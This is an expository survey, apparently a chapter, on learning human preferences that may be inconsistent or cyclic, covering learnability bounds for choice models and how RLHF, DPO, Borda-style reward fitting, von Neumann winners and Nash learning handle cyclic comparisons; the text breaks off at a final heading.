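*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for inconsistency in existing datasets by comparing the scores that the same annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts. Scores that differ by at least 15 points count as inconsistent. In a dataset called PRISM, the typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs, and in another, PluriHarms, on about a third. But an annotator may have had a good reason to score two similar prompts differently, and this method cannot separate such sensitivity to context from noise.

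### One inconsistent person or many consistent people

Pooling people's answers can create an inconsistency that no individual has. If three people each rank the options by a different one of the three criteria in the running example, their majority votes form the same cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A learner that saw only the pooled answers could not distinguish these three people from one person who gave the noisy cyclic answers of the running example. If it knew who gave each answer, it could learn each person's ranking without error.

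The kidney studies show how much pooling can raise the error floor. On the three controversial questions, a learner that had to give the same answer for everyone would be wrong 28–47% of the time, compared with 12–14% for a learner that knew each person's usual answer. Most of the pooled error therefore comes from differences between people.

Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to people's choices, and the difference between same-person and cross-person agreement looks much smaller there. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73%. When the researchers replaced the answers with those of a perfectly consistent rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89%, which means that much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers. The gap between 80%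 and 73% is hard to interpret because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had more data.

Keeping track of who gave each answer may not be enough if each person answers only one question. Suppose half of a population ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly. The same happens in a second population where half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, although nobody in it shares a ranking with anyone in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a general result that pairwise comparisons from a mixed group cannot identify the types of annotator in it, and that learners need rankings of at least three responses. Asking each person to rank all three options would tell the two populations apart.

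## Models of choice that allow for inconsistency

In the Dutch experiment, the best-fitting utility functions mispredicted about 11% of choices on average, and the best ranking for Tversky's first participant mispredicted 38%. A wider hypothesis class, with models of inconsistent people as well as people with rankings, can lower these minimum error rates, but the learner then needs more data.

The class of all patterns of answers is the widest possible, so it fits every cycle but needs the most data. Researchers have also studied narrower classes that each allow for a particular kind of inconsistency.

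### Choosing from menus

People often choose from more than two options. Four options make 11 menus of at least two options, and there are 20,736 ways to pick one option from each menu. Only 24 of these choice functions follow a single ranking of the options.

Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that the choice functions that follow a ranking of N options are PAC-learnable from a number of examples proportional to N. He also proved that this is optimal among classes that treat all options alike, meaning that renaming the options turns any member of the class into another member. So for a learner that knows nothing about particular options, a rational person's choices are about as easy to learn as any. In an earlier working paper, *Learnability and Rationality of Choice* (2001), Kalai asked how far learnability could replace rationality as an assumption in economics.

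Some irrational people are about as easy to learn as rational ones. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, mention diners who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Someone who always picks the second-best option in some ranking breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a new cheapest wine changes which of the existing wines she orders. But there are no more such patterns of choice than there are rankings, so with ten options, the earlier bound of about 360 examples holds for her too. If the learner doesn't know whether she picks the best or the second-best option, it has twice as many candidates but needs only about 14 more examples, since the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The number of extra examples needed for a wider class depends on how many new patterns it adds, however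 irrational they are.

### Deciding by majority among criteria

The person in the running example decides by majority vote among three criteria. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studied committees that decide this way and noted that his results also apply to one person with several criteria.

Suppose a teacher knows someone's choices and wants to convey them to a student with as few examples as possible. If the student knows that the choices follow a ranking of 100 options, the teacher needs 99 examples, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, and the student can infer the rest by transitivity. If the student knows only that the person chooses whichever option is better on at least two of three criteria, the teacher may need to show all 4,950 pairs.

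Salant shows why with five options. The person's choices follow the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the teacher has shown every pair except 1 and 5. The answer seems obvious, but the person's three criteria might rank the options like this:

- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- 5, 1, 2, 3, 4
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 1

A majority of these criteria agrees with all nine examples but favours 5 over 1. Tversky looked for a cycle of the same form among his five gambles.

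A similar construction can reverse any one pair in any ranking. An observer therefore can't confirm that a person with three criteria is transitive without seeing her choose from every pair. New options are also harder to add. If a person chooses by a ranking, two examples are enough to place a new option, one comparing it with each of its neighbours. If she chooses by a majority of criteria, the observer may need to see it compared with every existing option.

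It helps a great deal if the person says how the options compare on each of the three criteria. The teacher can then convey three separate rankings, which takes at most 3 × 99 = 297 examples for 100 options.

Approximate learning is also much easier than exact learning, because a learner that is allowed a few mistakes can still succeed if it misses a single reversed pair. Salant proved that the VC dimension for majorities of three criteria is at least 3(N − 2) and less than 99N, so it grows in proportion to N, as it does for rankings. He also gives an upper bound of 3N log₂ N, which is lower than 99N unless there are billions of options.

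The table below compares the classes for 100 options. The last column gives a number of random comparisons that is enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, if the person's pattern is in the class. It is calculated from the bound that counts hypotheses.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Comparisons that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 99 | 7,300 |
| Majorities of three criteria | 294 to 1,993 | 22,000 |
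| All patterns | 4,950 | 69,000 |

Salant's proof that the dimension is less than 99N has three steps:

1. Suppose majorities of three rankings can answer some set of M questions in every possible way. In any pattern of answers, each answer agrees with at least two of the three rankings behind it, so at least one of those rankings agrees with two thirds of the pattern or more.
2. A single ranking agrees this closely with at most about one in 2^(0.08M) of all possible patterns. To cover every pattern, there must be at least 2^(0.08M) rankings that answer the M questions differently.
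3. Rankings have a VC dimension of only N − 1, which limits how many different ways they can answer M questions. This limit grows more slowly than 2^(0.08M), and there are too few rankings once M reaches 99N.

The first step also limits how much a learner can gain by moving from rankings to majorities of three criteria. One of the person's criteria always agrees with at least two thirds of her choices, so the error floor for rankings is at most one third. For the circular preference, it is exactly one third.

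More criteria require more data. For N options and an odd number of criteria r, the VC dimension is at least Nr − r², which is 1,275 for 100 options and 15 criteria. With enough criteria, a majority can produce any pattern of choices, so the learner again faces the widest class. Kalai conjectured in his working paper that choices that genuinely combine the preferences of a large society are never learnable. But Salant found that even a very large society's choices are learnable if none of its votes are close. If every decision has the support of at least a share 1/2 + α of the members, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to N, whatever the number of members, though it rises steeply as α shrinks.

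These results concern the amount of data, but computation may still be an obstacle. Salant does not give an efficient way to find three criteria that fit a set of answers, and he leaves open whether a computer can efficiently check whether such criteria exist.

### A different ranking for different menus

A person might also have several rankings and use one at a time. In a story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frogs' legs. She may think that a restaurant serving frogs' legs has a good chef. Two rankings explain her choices, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without.

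Kalai and colleagues also describe someone who chooses the most moral option unless it would cost her too much, in which case she acts selfishly. If she can either keep her money or give £50 to charity, she gives the £50. If she can also give £5,000, the most moral option costs too much, so she keeps everything. Adding an option she doesn't take has changed her choice between the other two. Two rankings, one by morality and one by self-interest, explain her choices.

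They call a choice explained if the chosen option comes first on that menu in at least one of the rankings. For N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any choice function:

1. Pick an option b that the person does not choose from the full menu.
2. For every other option a, make a ranking with a first and b second.
3. If she chooses a from some menu, the ranking that starts with a explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must lack some option x, so b comes first in the ranking that starts with x.

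Kalai and colleagues proved that as the number of options N grows, almost all choice functions need the full N − 1 rankings to explain them. An explanation that uses only a few rankings is therefore informative when it fits the choices. But if the data consist only of pairwise choices, any ranking and its reverse together fit every possible set of choices, since each option in a pair wins in one of them, so the explanation predicts nothing.

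To make predictions, the learner also needs a rule for when each ranking applies. In the restaurant story, the ranking depends on whether a particular dish is on the menu. With ten options, there are at most 10 × (10!)² combinations of a dish and two rankings. The hypothesis-counting bound then gives about 710 random menus, roughly twice as many as for a single ranking.

The number of rankings can also be a misleading measure of complexity. Explaining the choices of someone who always picks the second-best of ten options takes four rankings. Kalai and colleagues also consider a voter who orders candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one. With 100 candidates, explaining her choices takes between 41 and 91 rankings, although a single order and a short rule describe them completely.

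Some of the apparent switching may be error. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, gives a version of the restaurant story with ten main courses and diners who sometimes make mistakes. On average, the best single ranking explains 47% of their choices and the best two explain 93%. A third ranking adds only three percentage points, and a nearly perfect fit takes six rankings, which would count some mistakes as preferences. The Houtman-Maks index allows only one ranking, so it would treat most of the choices as mistakes.

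Liang instead assigns a penalty to every ranking and every unexplained choice, and minimises the total. With enough data and suitable penalties, this method finds the true number of rankings with high probability if the rankings differ enough and mistakes are rare enough. The method can also be applied to real purchases. In a study of 500 consumers, Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur needed five preferences to fit the data perfectly, and Liang's method identifies some of the five as noise.

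Finding the rankings themselves is harder. Liang proved that most sets of several rankings imply the same possible choices as some other set, so a learner that sees only choices cannot tell the two sets apart, even if nobody makes mistakes. Under certain conditions, a learner that also knows the context of each choice can find the exact rankings.

### Uncertain and delayed outcomes

A wider class can take more data to learn even if all the preferences in it are complete and transitive. Basu and Echenique compared models of choice between bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world occurs. In the simplest model, expected utility, a person gives each state a probability and prefers the bet with the higher expected payoff. If the payoffs already measure how much she values the money, this model's VC dimension equals the number of states.

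People often depart from this model. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

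Two more general models can explain her choices. In max-min expected utility, she considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst expected payoff. She prefers red to black because red wins a third of the time, while there may be no black balls. She prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because the first wins two thirds of the time, while the second might win only a third of the time. In Choquet expected utility, she gives a weight to every set of states, and the weight of "black or yellow" can exceed the sum of the weights of black and yellow.

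The Choquet model needs far more data because the number of sets of states doubles with each additional state. With ten states, its VC dimension is at least 252, compared with 10 for expected utility. With 20 states, it is at least 184,756, compared with 20.

For max-min expected utility, the dimension is 2 with two states but infinite with three or more. Suppose each question asks whether she would accept a bet or prefer a certain payoff of zero. With three states, one can construct any number of bets, each with its own probability distribution under which that bet loses on average and all the others gain. Including that distribution in her range makes her reject that bet and no other. Every pattern of answers therefore fits some range of probabilities, however long the questionnaire is. Basu and Echenique note that the dimension becomes finite if the learner assumes that her range, pictured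 as a geometric shape, has at most a fixed number of corners. Without any such model, the dimension is infinite even for rational preferences over a continuum, since a questionnaire of any length can avoid repeating an option.

By contrast, allowing for preferences that change over time can require only a small change to the model. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 366 days to $100 in 365 days. If she can choose again after a year, she will change her mind. Exponential discounting cannot explain this, because it reduces the value of a payment by the same factor for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it divides the value of a payment t days away by 1 + αt. With α = 0.2, tomorrow's $110 is worth about $92 today, but after a year's delay one more day makes little difference.

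*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) proves that for exponential and hyperbolic discounting, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of time periods. If the learner allows any set of weights that decrease over time, the dimension is roughly equal to the number of periods. Hyperbolic discounting therefore allows for a common form of inconsistency without the much larger VC dimension of the more flexible model.

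### Learning from purchases

A shopper chooses from an enormous menu of all the baskets she can afford. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that finding a utility function that fits her past purchases is easier than predicting her future ones.

Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2006 that if a learner knows only that a shopper never values a basket less for having more in it, no finite number of observed purchases is enough to guarantee useful predictions of her later ones across all distributions of prices and budgets. The class of purchasing rules that fit this assumption has infinite fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of VC dimension for functions with numerical values. A shopper could therefore pass every test of consistency and still be impossible to predict. Beigman and Vohra also found that the dimension becomes finite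 under a condition that limits sudden jumps in purchases.

Stronger assumptions make prediction practical. Suppose each good has a fixed value per unit, so the shopper buys goods in order of value for money until her budget or the supply runs out. If coffee costs £3 and tea costs £2, and she buys coffee but no tea, a unit of coffee must be worth at least 1.5 times as much to her as a unit of tea. Zadimoghaddam and Roth give a learner that collects such limits for every pair of goods. The number of purchases it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

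Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to roughly d/ε purchases for d goods and an error of ε, and proved that no learner can do much better. They also studied a wider class in which the value of each good falls in steps as the shopper buys more of it. For example, a shopper may want one packet of coffee but have little use for a fifth. If the learner knows where the steps occur, the number of purchases it needs grows at most in proportion to the number of goods times the number of steps per good.

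Balcan and colleagues extend their results to the agnostic setting, for shoppers who sometimes act against their own preferences. For the shopper who wants only one packet of coffee, the lowest achievable error may be high in the class with fixed values and much lower in the class with steps.

### Recovering a preference that may be cyclic

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, drop PAC learning's demand for a single sufficient number of examples and require only that the learner's answer converge to the person's true preference as the data grow. Their learner chooses the preference in the class that disagrees with the fewest of her answers, as the agnostic learner of rankings did. They prove that it converges, in the sense that the probability of being close to the true preference approaches one, under these main conditions:

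- The researcher draws the options in each comparison independently from a distribution that covers the whole space of options, and the person is almost never indifferent between them.
- She chooses the option she prefers more than half the time. Her error rate can vary between pairs and can come arbitrarily close to one half.
- Her preference belongs to the hypothesis class, and every preference in the class is complete and continuous. Continuity means that if she strictly prefers x to y, she also strictly prefers options very close to x to options very close to y.
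- Every preference in the class is locally strict. If x is at least as good as y, then there are options as close as one likes to x and y for which the first is strictly better. This rules out whole regions of options between which a person is indifferent.
- The class is closed, so if a sequence of preferences in the class converges, its limit is also in the class.

The conditions do not include transitivity. A person might compare colours on a colour wheel and prefer whichever is less than half a turn clockwise from the other. Her preference cycles among three evenly spaced colours, but it is complete, continuous and locally strict. The learner can recover it from noisy answers if the class contains it and meets the other conditions.

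Learning can fail if the class is not closed. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, Bob chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. Under a rival hypothesis, he prefers the larger of any two numbers above some tiny threshold but likes 0 as much as 1. If no question includes 0, a rival with a low enough threshold fits any finite set of his answers. As the data grow, a learner could keep choosing rivals with lower and lower thresholds and never discover that Bob likes 0 least. These rivals converge to a preference that is not locally strict, so a closed class of locally strict preferences cannot contain them all.

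Convergence does not depend on the VC dimension, so it is possible even for some classes that are not PAC-learnable. For those classes, the amount of data needed may depend on the person, and the learner may be unable to work it out in advance. If the dimension is finite, Chambers and colleagues give a bound on the data needed that holds for everyone in the class. The bound is proportional to ln(1/δ)/r², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Any preference noticeably different from the true one matches fewer of the person's choices than the true one does, and r is the smallest such difference.

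Recovering a preference does not always recover a particular utility function. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that a sequence of utility functions can fit more and more of a person's choices, and even converge, without approaching the function that produced those choices. This can happen even when the economic model allows only one utility function for each preference. For bets with monetary payoffs, they prove that the problem disappears in many standard models if people always prefer a bet that pays more in every state.

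## Fitting one reward to cyclic preferences

Most developers who train AI systems on human comparisons give each option a single score, so their hypothesis class contains only rankings. No set of scores fits a cyclic preference, but training still produces scores, and the ranking they imply can depend on which comparisons people happened to make.

### How developers turn comparisons into a reward

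The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi divide it into three stages:

1. Developers train a language model to imitate good responses.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their answers. The reward model gives each response a score, called its reward.
3. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it was after stage 1.

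A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where r(x) and r(y) are the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of log 2, or about 0.69, gives two thirds. Read the other way, the difference in rewards is the log-odds of the choice, log(P/(1 − P)).

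Developers choose the rewards that minimise the logistic loss. Each answer adds −log q to the loss, where q is the probability the model gave that answer. An answer the model gave 90% adds 0.11, and one it gave 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. On any one question, the average loss is lowest when q matches how often the person gives that answer.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward model can represent the true rewards, the best fit has the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a procedure that recovers the scores of N options from a modest number of comparisons, proportional to N log³ N.

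### No reward fits the circle

In the noisy version of the running example, a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability two thirds. The log-odds of each choice are log 2, so they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around the circle. For any rewards, the differences around the circle add up to zero:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

The best fit gives all three options the same reward. Moving any set of rewards one place around the circle, so that b gets a's reward, c gets b's, and a gets c's, leaves the loss unchanged because the person treats the three options alike. Averaging the original rewards with their two rotations makes them all equal, and because the loss is convex, the average cannot have a higher loss than the original rewards.

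The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every question. Its average loss is log 2, or 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. Guesses of her answers based on the model would be wrong half the time, while those based on the ranking with the fewest errors would be wrong 44% of the time.

The rewards would be the same if she were indifferent between the options, or if her preferences cycled in the opposite direction. The loss would also be 0.693 in all three cases. A developer who looked only at the rewards and the loss would miss a preference that is clear from her answers to each question.

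### Leaving out one question

Now suppose nobody asks her to compare c with a. Two log-odds remain, and rewards can match both exactly if a scores log 2 more than b and b scores log 2 more than c. The fitted ranking is a, b, c. It implies that she would choose a over c 80% of the time, when she actually does so a third of the time. Leaving out a different question puts a different option on top:

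| Question left out | Fitted ranking | Prediction for that question | Her actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | b, c, a | b, 80% of the time | a, 67% of the time |
| b or c | c, a, b | c, 80% of the time | b, 67% of the time |
| c or a | a, b, c | a, 80% of the time | c, 67% of the time |

In each case, the model predicts her answers to the other two questions as well as any predictor could, so testing it on new answers to those questions would not reveal the problem.

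If she does compare c with a, but only half as often as she makes each of the other comparisons, the best fit still ranks the options a, b, c, although the predicted probabilities are only 54% to 58%. Any shortfall, however small, breaks the tie in the same way.

When preferences are cyclic, the fitted reward depends partly on which comparisons are in the dataset. If a reward could fit her preferences exactly, any set of questions that connected all the options would lead to the same result. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what reward a given dataset produces, whereas many earlier papers study how quickly a learner recovers a true one. This dependence on the dataset is hard to avoid in practice because 100 possible responses to a single prompt make 4,950 pairs, and people will compare few of them.

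### Ordering options by their average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data, rewards that can take any value, and a penalty on large rewards.

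This is because, leaving the penalty aside, the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. An option with a higher reward is predicted to win more often against each rival, so its actual average must be higher too. In the running example, every option wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third of the time against the other, so all three tie.

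The Borda count can also get a ranking wrong when there is no cycle. In the earlier example of a person who ranks the options a, b, c but flips 40% of her answers about a and 5% of the rest, b wins more often on average than a. The fitted model predicts that she would choose a over b 44% of the time, but she does so 60% of the time. Her log-odds around the three options add up to about 2.9, further from zero than in the running example. A nonzero sum therefore shows that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but not that her preferences are cyclic.

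Adding a near-copy of an option also changes the Borda count. Suppose someone adds a reworded version of b to the three options in the cycle, and the person treats it like b and is indifferent between the two. Option a now has two rivals that it usually beats, so it comes first, with b and its copy next and c last, even though her preferences between a, b and c have not changed.

When the answers come from many people, the Borda count doesn't measure how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The fitted reward for that information is therefore low, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. Averaging each person's utility could give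 the opposite result. Annotators who understood the method could also misreport their preferences to influence the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model who had judged what. The wide ranges revealed where the two goals conflicted.

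### What a richer representation reveals

A reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of features, called a representation, and computes the reward from those features instead of storing a separate number for every response. Two responses with the same features therefore always get the same reward.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the excess loss of a reward model, which is its loss minus the lowest possible loss, into two parts. For a given pair of responses, let p be the true probability that people prefer the first, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that have the same features as this one. Then

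excess loss = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p. The equation is exact because q is the same for all pairs that look alike, so only the average of p within each group affects how well q fits.

The average of D(p, p̃) is the embedding loss, the information lost in the representation. The average of D(p̃, q) is the agreement cost, or how far the rewards are from matching the preferences that remain visible. Any agreement cost remaining under the best possible rewards is disagreement that no reward can express.

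Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the same cycle as the running example. Suppose a and c are seaside holidays, b is not, and the representation records only whether a holiday is by the sea. A seaside holiday beats b two thirds of the time if it is a and one third of the time if it is c. These rates average to one half, which hides the cycle. Equal rewards fit the averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess loss of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three holidays, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total excess loss is unchanged.

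A richer representation can raise the agreement cost because it separates options that the model previously treated as the same, and the new comparisons may form cycles. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this cost for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the probabilities p̃. For each trio of responses, they square the sum of the log-odds around the trio and multiply the result by the smallest p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs. The agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average of these products. In the running example, the bound is 0.053, close to the actual cost of 0.057.

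They tested the trade-off on synthetic data and three sets of human judgments: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot dialogues). Two pretrained language encoders supplied the features for the human data. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

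Adding features cannot raise the total loss of the best possible fit, because a reward model can ignore them and give the same rewards as before. The increase in this last result probably comes from how Dong and colleagues obtained the rewards. In the DPO tests, for instance, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards over responses with the same features, without refitting the rewards for each representation.

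Training the representation and the reward together does not reliably find the best balance either. In another test on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting the reward and making high-reward responses more common, and the total excess loss grew. They also prove that this process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them.

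### How likely pooled answers are to form cycles

Pooling several people's rankings can create cycles even when each person's ranking is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three annotators. The probability that there is no cycle falls exponentially in some power of the number of responses.

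The theorem assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn at random from the Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way, and so on.

The simplest case, with equal weights, shows why cycles become so likely as the number of responses grows. The majority preferences of three annotators form a cycle on any trio of responses with probability 1/18, independently for trios that share no responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten such trios, so the chance of a cycle is at least about 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%.

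This theorem concerns a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about adding annotators. Adding annotators can make cycles less likely. In the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights differ, the majority will almost certainly agree with the order of the weights once there are enough annotators. The cycles in the theorem come from small panels. More annotators would not remove a cycle that reflects lasting differences between groups, such as three equal groups that each rank the options by a different criterion.

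A cycle somewhere among 300 responses may also matter little. If it involves three responses of nearly equal quality, a single ranking could still predict almost all majority preferences. The theorem shows that an exact fit is unlikely, but it does not give the smallest error a single reward can achieve.

### Does any misfit make learning much slower?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims that any departure from the Bradley-Terry model, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed to rank n options from order n log n to order n². The proof does not support this. Let γ be the largest gap between the true probabilities and the best Bradley-Terry predictions. Guo derives a lower bound of log n/(4γ²) comparisons, then treats it as if it were of order n²/γ², which is far larger. Guo also states in the proof that the n log n rate still holds when γ is below a certain threshold,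 which contradicts the claim that any departure raises it.

For a fixed number of options, a sudden jump is impossible. Suppose a learner succeeds with 10,000 comparisons when the model is exactly right. If γ is one in a billion, all the answers would match those from the exact model with probability at least 99.999%, so the learner would succeed almost as often.

Larger departures may still require many more comparisons. In Guo's simulations with 100 options, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329. Learners that must recover the exact order from random pairs could also need a number of comparisons quadratic in n, because two neighbouring options rarely come up together. But a learner that only has to come close to the best ranking can use the agnostic bound, which holds for any pattern of answers and grows in proportion to n.

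### A winner that always exists

A learner can look for a lottery over the options instead of a ranking. In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues proposed a target called the von Neumann winner, a lottery whose draw beats any given option at least half the time, counting ties as half a win. Such a lottery exists for any pattern of pairwise preferences.

The name refers to John von Neumann's theorem about games between two players with opposed interests. In this case, each player names an option, and the person's preference decides who wins. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage if both play well. The theorem guarantees that there is a way of choosing options at random, with fixed probabilities, that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent names.

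In the running example, the von Neumann winner is the lottery that picks each option with probability 1/3. Against a, it is equally likely to draw a, which ties and counts as 1/2, b, which wins with probability 1/3, or c, which wins with probability 2/3. The average is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 against b and c, and every other lottery averages below 1/2 against at least one option.

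The von Neumann winner's probabilities are less intuitive when some preferences in the cycle are stronger than others. Suppose the person chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 60% of the time, and c over a 60% of the time. The Borda count ranks a first because it beats b by a wide margin. But the von Neumann winner gives c probability two thirds, and a and b one sixth each. Option c gets the most weight because it beats a, and the only option that beats c is b, which loses badly to a.

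Unlike the Borda count, the von Neumann winner is not materially affected by near-copies. If someone adds a reworded version of b, the two versions share b's probability and the other options keep theirs. How often each question comes up does not matter either, provided the learner has enough answers to estimate every preference probability. If its estimates are all within five percentage points of the truth, the lottery it computes wins at least 45% of the time against any option. For ten options, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that about 1,500 answers to each of the 45 questions are enough to reach this accuracy with 95% confidence. If a question is left out, its probability is visibly missing, whereas a fitted reward fills the gap with a prediction.

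### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to language models in 2024, calling it Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a neural network that takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other, and which can therefore represent cycles. Two language models then play a game in which each does better by producing responses that people would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

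Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. In that case, if there are no ties, it mixes at least three. A model trained to maximise a reward instead tends to give the single response with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences.

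It does so only in some cases. If 80% of students prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, the equilibrium never shows the grant information. Like the Borda count, Nash learning depends on how many people prefer a response, not how much they care.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Another approach keeps the rewards and adds a second part for the preferences they cannot represent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a theorem that any table of pairwise log-odds is the sum of a ranked part and a cyclic part. The ranked part is a difference between two rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the cyclic part, each option's log-odds against the others average to zero.

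An option's reward in the ranked part is its average log-odds against all the options, including itself. In the running example, each option has log-odds of log 2 against one rival and −log 2 against the other, so all the rewards are zero and the whole preference is cyclic. In the uneven circle, the rewards are about 0.6 for a, 0 for c and −0.6 for b, and the cyclic part adds about 1.0 to each of the log-odds of a over b, b over c, and c over a. The rewards of a and b differ by about 1.2, so the log-odds of a over b are about 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%.

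To apply this to language models, Huang and colleagues train a network that gives each response a reward and a vector (a list of numbers). The rewards supply the ranked part, and a formula that compares two responses' vectors supplies the cyclic part. An earlier system, the General Preference Model, used only vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that, for vectors of any fixed length, there are cycles for which a vector-only model cannot represent another response that beats every response in the cycle. Their model can represent such a response by giving it a high enough reward.

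The network also needs to process each response only once. Earlier preference models processed each pair of responses together, so comparing 100 responses took thousands of runs.

The combined model did better than both the Bradley-Terry model and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The gain was 1.23% when Huang and colleagues built the combined model on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model. This is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, since a more flexible model might improve for other reasons. The gains were especially clear on questions with several equally good answers, which involve ties rather than cycles.

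### Would anyone want a lottery?

Suppose a, b and c are cities, and the person asks a system where she should live. If the system follows the von Neumann winner, it picks a city at random. She may reasonably want a reason for the answer, and the same answer if she asks again. She might even prefer moving to b for certain to taking part in the lottery. Her comparisons can't rule this out, because none of them involved a lottery. Using the von Neumann winner assumes that a lottery should be judged by how often its result would win a comparison.

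Defenders of the lottery can reply that whichever single city the system recommends, there is another that she would choose over it two thirds of the time. The lottery avoids favouring one city when her preferences give no basis for doing so. It is needed only when no option beats all the others, because an option that does is itself the von Neumann winner. Language models already draw their responses at random, and across many users a lottery gives different people different answers.

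This reply is more convincing for requests that a system handles thousands of times, such as suggesting a recipe, than for a decision that someone makes once. If the die picks a, she would still choose c over it two thirds of the time, and it does not help her that the lottery was fair beforehand. The system could instead show her all three cities and explain that her preferences between them form a cycle.

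## From predicted choices to values

A learner that doesn't assume a person's preferences form a ranking can predict her choices almost as well as possible, even if those preferences are cyclic. It may still not learn what she values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict each time she smokes and still be wrong about whether she values smoking.

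### Planners and rewards

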